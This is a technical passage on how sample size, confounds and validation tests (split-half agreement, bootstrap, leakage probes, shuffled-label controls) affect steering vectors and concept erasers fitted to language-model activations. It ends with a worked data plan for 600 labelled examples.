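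The model of side effects predicts this. If the user can accept side effects only up to a certain size, the highest usable strength is proportional to 1/√(1 + ρ/n), assuming equal sensitivity in all directions. With ρ = 24, a vector from 20 pairs reaches the limit at 67% of the strength that the true δ would allow, and one from 200 pairs reaches it at 94%. The formula holds only for small pushes, so it may underestimate the difference at strengths where the text breaks down.

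The evidence is limited. Bas and Novak illustrate the result with a single persona, a vegan, at strengths from 1 to 10. They don't report results for repeated random subsets of each size, which would separate the effect of size from the effect of which examples were drawn. Their examples combine a few prompts with many questions, so a larger dataset may also cover a wider range of contexts. Steered responses were also less relevant in general, averaging 44 out of 100, compared with 79 and 82 for two models that they prompted to show the behaviour. A noisy vector may account for some of that difference, but steering strongly along an accurate vector would also reduce relevance.

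None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of sample size on the behavioural side effects of steering or erasure. That would require fitting many vectors on random subsets of different sizes from the same pool, applying them at the same on-target strength, and measuring behaviour unrelated to the concept. Braun drew such subsets but compared the resulting vectors rather than their side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects carefully but did not vary the number of examples. Uppaal and colleagues refitted their edit on three samples of the same size.

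The closest evidence comes from weight editing. When Gupta and colleagues estimated a covariance matrix from fewer vectors, the edits still succeeded but changed more neighbouring facts. They varied only the sample size, but their method is a different kind of edit from steering or concept erasure. Because it uses an inverse covariance, the result supports the calculations for LEACE more directly than those for a mean difference.

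### Errors that more data doesn't remove

A steering vector can also be wrong because of confounding, where the examples with the concept differ from the others in some additional way. If most of the angry texts in a dataset are about traffic and the calm ones are not, the mean difference includes a direction for traffic. As the sample grows, sampling error shrinks toward zero, but the estimate converges on δ + b instead of δ, where b is the extra difference. A large sample therefore gives a stable vector that still makes the model write about traffic.

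Contrastive covariance steering is the filtering method of Xenos and colleagues from the previous section. It tries to remove b by using data on other concepts. If μ_c is the mean activation for concept c and μ_G is the average of these means, the concept's displacement is δ_c = μ_c − μ_G. Its scatter is

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

where Σ_c is the covariance among the concept's own examples. The scatter along a direction is large if the examples vary a lot along it or if their mean lies far from μ_G.

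For a target concept t, the method subtracts the average scatter S̄ of all the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r:

A_t = S_t − rS̄.

The k leading eigenvectors of A_t, which form the columns of a matrix W, span the directions in which the target has much more scatter than a typical other concept. The steering vector is the part of the target's displacement that lies in this subspace:

v_t = WWᵀδ_t.

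In an invented example of the filter, the first coordinate represents the concept and the second the topic. The target's displacement is (2, 3), whose cosine with the topic direction is 0.83. If Σ_t is the identity, S_t is [[5, 6], [6, 10]]. The other concepts cover many topics, so let their average scatter be [[1, 0], [0, 16]]. With r = 1, A_t is [[4, 6], [6, −6]], and its leading eigenvector is (0.91, 0.42). Keeping only this direction (k = 1) lowers the cosine with the topic from 0.83 to 0.42. With r = 3, it falls to 0.15. The method receives no topic labels, so it can identify the topic as irrelevant only because the other concepts vary along it.

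The topic-skewed test from the previous section shows how well the filter handles a planted confound. Xenos and colleagues grouped the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one dominated by a single topic. On the skewed set, the score of the unfiltered displacement δ_t fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the filtered vector scored 0.543. Using the topic labels to remove the topic direction gave a score of 0.583, so the filter closed about 86% of the gap between the unfiltered vector and the one corrected with labels.

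Because the two training sets were the same size, a shortage of examples can't explain the drop. The damage to the vector was also large compared with typical sampling error. The unfiltered vector's cosine with the planted topic was 0.85, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the topic was at most 0.53. In the noisiest case considered earlier, with ρ = 24, sampling error alone would reduce the cosine with δ to 0.53 only if the user had about nine pairs. That user could easily reduce the error by collecting more pairs, but collecting more examples with the same mix of topics would leave the skewed vector almost unchanged.

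Confounds can arise without anyone planting them. Xenos and colleagues projected some of their steering vectors onto the model's vocabulary to see which words scored highest for each. For a concept about dates in programming, the top words for the plain mean difference were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those for the filtered vector were terms from date-handling code. We can't tell from this example alone whether the unrelated words came from a confound or from sampling error.

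The filter probably also removes some sampling error, because it discards directions in which all the concepts vary a lot, and sampling error is largest there. But S_t and δ_t come from the same few examples of the target concept, so if those examples happen to share a peculiarity that other concepts lack, the filter keeps it as if it were part of the concept.

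## How can one tell whether a fitted direction or eraser has had enough data?

Users can check a direction or an eraser by fitting it on separate parts of the labelled data and comparing the results. For a steering vector, it is usually enough that the vectors fitted on two halves of the data agree. An eraser needs stricter tests, because its leakage appears only on activations that were not used to fit it. In every test below, all text from one document should stay on the same side of a split, along with any paraphrases, translations and contrast partners.

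### Agreement between two halves

Divide the examples at random into two halves, compute δ̂ from each, and take the cosine c between the two vectors. Repeat this for about 100 random splits and average. The full-sample vector then has a cosine with the true δ of about

√(2c/(1 + c)).

This follows from the cosine rule for mean differences. With n pairs, each half has n/2, and its estimate has a squared length of about ‖δ‖²(1 + 2ρ/n). The errors in the two estimates are independent and nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the estimates is c ≈ 1/(1 + 2ρ/n). Solving for ρ/n and substituting it into 1/√(1 + ρ/n) gives the formula. If c is 0.6, the formula gives √(1.2/1.6), or 0.87. So when the two half-sample estimates are 53° apart, the full-sample vector is off by only about 30°.

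The same algebra gives ρ = n(1 − c)/(2c), which predicts how much more data would help. With 200 pairs and c = 0.6, ρ is 67, and reaching a cosine of 0.95 would take about 620 pairs.

Without the square root, the expression is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses to correct reliability estimates from half the trials. Crystallographers use the version with the square root to judge their measurements. That version describes the correlation with the true signal only if there are no systematic errors, as *Making a difference in multi-data-set crystallography* notes.

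Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, provide data to check the rule. They generated matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, and compared each pair's vectors from separate sets of stories. With 8 stories per pole, two vectors had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Both results imply a ρ between about 9 and 13, so the rule, fitted to the 8-story results, would have predicted the 128-story results well. With 500 stories per pole, the rule predicts about 0.98, but the measured cosine was 0.994 to 0.995. Balancing the sets by language and genre could explain the difference, because it removes some noise.

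Good classification doesn't show that a direction is stable, since the 8-story vectors already separated held-out stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It used 60 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on fifteen topics, split into halves that shared no topics, and computed a sentiment direction from each half. Across four models, the two directions had cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. At the layer with the lowest cosine, a classifier still labelled 62.5% of messages correctly. The formula gives a cosine of about 0.43 between that layer's direction and the true one.

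High split-half agreement can also be misleading, because it measures only sampling error and a confound that affects both halves doesn't lower it. At one layer, Said and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.943 for a Yoruba sentiment direction, but that direction had an overlap of 0.997 with the one separating long messages from short ones. The directions fitted on both halves had captured length instead of sentiment.

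Split-half agreement also sets a ceiling on the expected cosine between the estimated directions for two concepts. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.87 with its true direction and the estimation errors are independent, the expected cosine between the estimates is at most 0.75, even if the true directions are the same. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a ceiling to compare directions for two kinds of error, with each patient's data in only one half. The ceiling doesn't hold if the estimates share estimation errors. When Said and colleagues compared directions from original sentences with directions from the same sentences translated into English and back, all fifteen cosines exceeded the ceiling.

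### Bootstrap and learning curves

The bootstrap draws n examples from the sample with replacement, refits the vector, and repeats this several hundred times. It is useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the change in a model's answers. But the cosine between a refitted vector and the original overstates accuracy, because the original already contains the sample's error. If the average cosine is b, the cosine with the true δ is about

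√(2 − 1/b²).

In the case above, where the true value is 0.87, b would be 0.89. The gap grows with more noise. If the two classes don't differ at all, b is still about 0.71.

Bootstrapping can leave a covariance matrix without an inverse, because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. For example, the sample covariance of 6,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions has an inverse, but a bootstrap sample contains only about 3,800 distinct activations, too few for its covariance to have one. Duplicates also inflate split-half agreement if copies of one document end up in both halves. Said and colleagues avoided this by leaving out one topic at a time to get intervals for agreement, and bootstrapped only the accuracy of a fixed classifier.

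A learning curve shows how the vector changes as the sample grows. Many users compare vectors from subsets with the vector from the full sample, but that curve rises to 1 even when the data are pure noise. For pure noise, the expected cosine between the vector from m examples and the vector from the N examples that include them is about √(m/N), which is 0.55 for 150 out of 500. Braun's reference vector also came from a sample that included the subsets. By the earlier calculation, a cosine of 0.95 with that reference at 150 pairs would mean a cosine of only about 0.93 with the true δ.

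It is better to compare subsets that share no examples. If c is the cosine between directions fitted to two separate subsets of m pairs each, then 1/c − 1 is about ρ/m. Plotting 1/c − 1 against 1/m should therefore give a straight line through the origin with slope ρ. If 1/c − 1 instead levels off above zero as m grows, this suggests that the subsets differ systematically, for instance because each covers different topics.

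### Leakage on three separate sets

A high split-half cosine isn't enough for an eraser, because the cosine mostly reflects high-variance directions, while a linear classifier can use all of them. Leakage has to be measured on three sets of documents:

- set A, to fit the eraser
- set B, to train a probe on erased activations
- set C, to score the probe

A probe at chance on set A, the data used to fit the eraser, doesn't show that the eraser had enough data. Every eraser passes this test, even one fitted on ten examples or on shuffled labels. Using A only to train the probe or only to score it doesn't help much. A probe trained on A has no mean difference to learn from, and a probe trained on B but scored on A gives both classes the same average score.

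Choices such as the layer, the amount of shrinkage and the probe's regularisation shouldn't depend on set C either. He and colleagues set aside a tenth of both A and B for these choices. With few examples, a user can rotate the roles of the sets so that every document is in C once.

The score on set C can still miss leakage, because a probe trained on a small set B detects it poorly. It is useful to compare this score with that of the same kind of probe trained on the same number of examples before erasure. If the probe was already close to chance before erasure, the test has little power to detect leakage.

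### Why a probe can score below chance

If a user fits the eraser on all the data before splitting them to train and test a probe, the probe tends to score below chance. In the eight-example case from the beginning, LEACE leaves each class with two examples at (5, 2) and two at (3, 0). If the probe's training set contains the concept's two examples at (5, 2) and the other class's two at (3, 0), the probe learns that a high first coordinate indicates the concept. In the test set, the concept's remaining two examples are at (3, 0) and the other class's are at (5, 2), so the probe gets all four wrong.

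There are 36 ways to choose two training examples from each class. For a probe that assigns each example to the nearer class mean:

- in 18 splits, the training means are equal and the probe can only guess
- in 16 splits, it gets one test example out of four right
- in 2 splits, it gets none right

The average accuracy is 36%, and no split gives an expected accuracy above 50%.

The same happens in larger samples. The class means are equal over the whole set, so if they differ by g in one half, they must differ by −g in the other. In ten-fold cross-validation with balanced folds, the difference in the test fold is nine times as large as in the nine training folds combined and has the opposite sign.

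If the activations are rescaled so that the within-class covariance is the identity, and the probe scores examples along the training half's mean difference, the test classes lie about √(4d/n) standard deviations apart in the wrong direction. For d = 4,096 and n = 600 this is 5.2, which gives an AUROC of almost zero. With 121 examples per dimension, the AUROC would still be only about 0.45. If set C overlaps only partly with the eraser's fitting data, this bias can cancel real leakage and produce an AUROC of 0.5, which looks like successful erasure.

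Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they tried to remove confounds from brain scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size, which differs between men and women on average. They used regression to remove brain size from every feature in the whole dataset, then cross-validated a classifier. The classifier performed significantly below chance in many of the analyses.

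Simulations with features unrelated to the label reproduced the effect. Accuracy decreased as features were added and as the correlation between confound and label grew stronger. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, accuracy fell to 0%. In that case, the regression removes the label itself, much as an eraser does. Fitting the regression only on the training part of each fold brought the simulated accuracy back to 50% and gave above-chance results on the real scans.

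Discarding examples until the classes no longer differ in the confound isn't a safe alternative. When Snoek and colleagues did this, performance on the scans often rose. In a simulated dataset chosen to show the effect clearly, a classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong but only 20% of those kept. Balancing message lengths this way could make a concept look easier to detect than it is.

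### Shuffled labels, random directions and neutral text

Shuffling the labels shows what a method produces when there is nothing to find. For a mean difference, it also gives a second estimate of accuracy. Let δ̂₀ be the vector fitted on shuffled labels. Its average squared length is close to that of the sampling error in δ̂, so

cos²(δ̂, δ) ≈ 1 − ‖δ̂₀‖²/‖δ̂‖².

If the squared length of the vectors from shuffled labels averages a quarter of δ̂'s, the cosine is again 0.87. With contrast pairs, the labels should be swapped at random within each pair rather than shuffled across pairs. If all the passages in a document share a label, they should still share one after the shuffle. Otherwise their errors cancel more than they do under the real labels, and the shuffle underestimates the noise.

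To test for leakage, the user keeps the eraser fixed and shuffles only the labels the probe trains on. He and colleagues repeated this to find how high a score could get by chance, and set their threshold at the 97.5th percentile. For attackers who knew the task label, the threshold was an AUROC of 0.523 on the face data and 0.578 on the chest X-rays. A score of 0.57 on the X-rays would therefore be compatible with no leakage, but also with a fair amount of it.

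To test whether an effect on behaviour is specific to the fitted direction δ̂, a user can also steer with random directions of the same length. If k of B control directions have at least as large an effect, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so a user needs at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. Vectors fitted to shuffled labels and rescaled to the length of δ̂ are more realistic controls than directions drawn uniformly from all dimensions. Without the rescaling, these vectors are about as large as the error in δ̂, so steering with them shows roughly what that error does on its own.

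The last control compares the model's predictions on neutral text with and without the edit. As the previous section showed, the average side effect of a small push has one part that comes from δ and another that is proportional to 1/n. The second part doubles when the vector comes from half the examples. At the same steering strength, and without rescaling the vectors, the contribution of estimation error to the full-sample side effect is therefore about

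(average side effect of half-sample vectors) − (side effect of the full-sample vector).

If the half-sample vectors cause an average divergence of 0.0030 nats and the full-sample vector causes 0.0022, about 0.0008 of the 0.0022 comes from estimation error, the only part that more data could remove. This calculation assumes that error scales as 1/n, so it doesn't work for an eraser with an inverse covariance, whose error can grow much faster than that when n is close to d. An average over neutral text can also hide large changes in a few passages, so the most affected passages are worth reading.

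### Too few labels or too few activations?

An eraser can have too few labelled examples to estimate δ̂, too few activations to estimate Σ̂, or both. Changing the size of one sample while keeping the other fixed can show which is too small. The table lists the results to expect.

| Measurement | With more labelled examples | With more unlabelled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half cosine of δ̂ | rises | stays the same |
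| Leakage to a retrained linear probe | falls | stays about the same |
| Agreement between reading directions that differ only in their covariance | changes little | rises |
| Within-class part of the edit on new text | falls slightly | falls |

For the third row, divide the unlabelled documents into two halves, estimate a covariance from each, and compute two reading directions from the same δ̂. Then score new activations along both directions and let c be the correlation between the scores. Without shrinkage, and with more than two activations per dimension in total, c is about 1 − 2d/N, where N is the number of independent activations. The reading direction based on all N then produces scores whose correlation with the correct ones is about

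√((1 + c)/2).

This formula follows from the Gaussian result √(1 − d/N). It differs from the split-half formula for δ̂ because the error in an inverse doesn't shrink in proportion to 1/N. The formula can also be used to estimate N. If 50,000 tokens give c = 0.6, they are equivalent to only about 2d/(1 − c), or 20,000, independent activations. In that case, it is better to add documents than more tokens per document.

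Unlabelled text can be used for Σ̂ if its activations vary within each class in the same way as the labelled ones. The activations should come from the same model, layer and kind of token position, and should not include massive activations that the eraser won't encounter in use. One way to check this is to compare the variance of scores along the reading direction in new unlabelled text with the within-class variance in held-out labelled examples. The two variances should be similar if the concept is rare in the unlabelled text. If the variance is much larger in the labelled examples, the pooled covariance misses something that varies in them.

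Unlabelled text is best for estimating the covariance when the concept is rare in it. If δ is known, the concept's presence does no harm, because S⁻¹δ and Σ⁻¹δ point in the same direction however common the concept is. But if δ̂ is a noisy estimate, using S makes the eraser less accurate. The total covariance S includes the variance caused by the concept, so S⁻¹ gives less weight to the true δ than Σ⁻¹ does, but no less to the error in δ̂. For 600 labelled examples, d = 4,096 and D = 3, an eraser with the true Σ subtracts about 25% of the true mean difference from the activations. With the true S, this falls to 19% if 5% of the text contains the concept, and to 9% if half of it does.

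Unlabelled examples can also replace the class without the concept, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments. If a share π of them contains the concept, the expected difference is (1 − π)δ, so the direction is still right. But the unlabelled examples must resemble the labelled ones in everything except the concept, or the vector will include every other difference between them.

### A plan for 4,096 dimensions and 600 labelled examples

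Suppose a user has 300 examples with the concept and 300 without, each from a different document. The numbers below assume ρ = 24 and D = 3, and are calculated, not measured.

1. Check δ̂ by comparing random halves with 150 examples per class. The average cosine should be about 0.86, which implies 0.96 for the full sample and is enough for steering. If it were 0.6, the full-sample cosine would be 0.87, and reaching 0.95 would take about 1,850 labelled examples.

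2. Shuffle the labels and refit δ̂ at least 19 times. The shuffled vectors should have about 8% of δ̂'s squared length on average. Keep them as controls for step 5.

3. Collect unlabelled activations for the covariance, since 600 examples can't give an invertible one. Ten tokens from each of 5,000 documents make 50,000 activations. If tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.1, these are worth about 46,000 independent ones for estimating variances. Reading directions from the two halves should then produce scores with a correlation of about 0.82, which implies 0.95 for the whole pool.

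4. Measure leakage by dividing the labelled documents into five groups of 120. Fit the eraser on three groups, train the probe on the fourth, score it on the fifth, and rotate. If the probe takes its covariance from the unlabelled pool, its AUROC should be about 0.70 before erasure and 0.67 after. The threshold from shuffled labels should be near 0.55, so the test will detect the leakage.

5. Compare the side effects on neutral text of δ̂, the half-sample vectors and the shuffled-label vectors. If the half-sample vectors have much larger side effects than δ̂, more labelled examples would make steering cleaner.

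In this case, the user can refit δ̂ on all 600 examples and steer with it if the checks for confounds are also clean. The eraser isn't suitable for hiding the concept, because even when fitted on all 600 examples it would leave the best linear classifier with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 before erasure. Lowering that figure would require more labelled examples.
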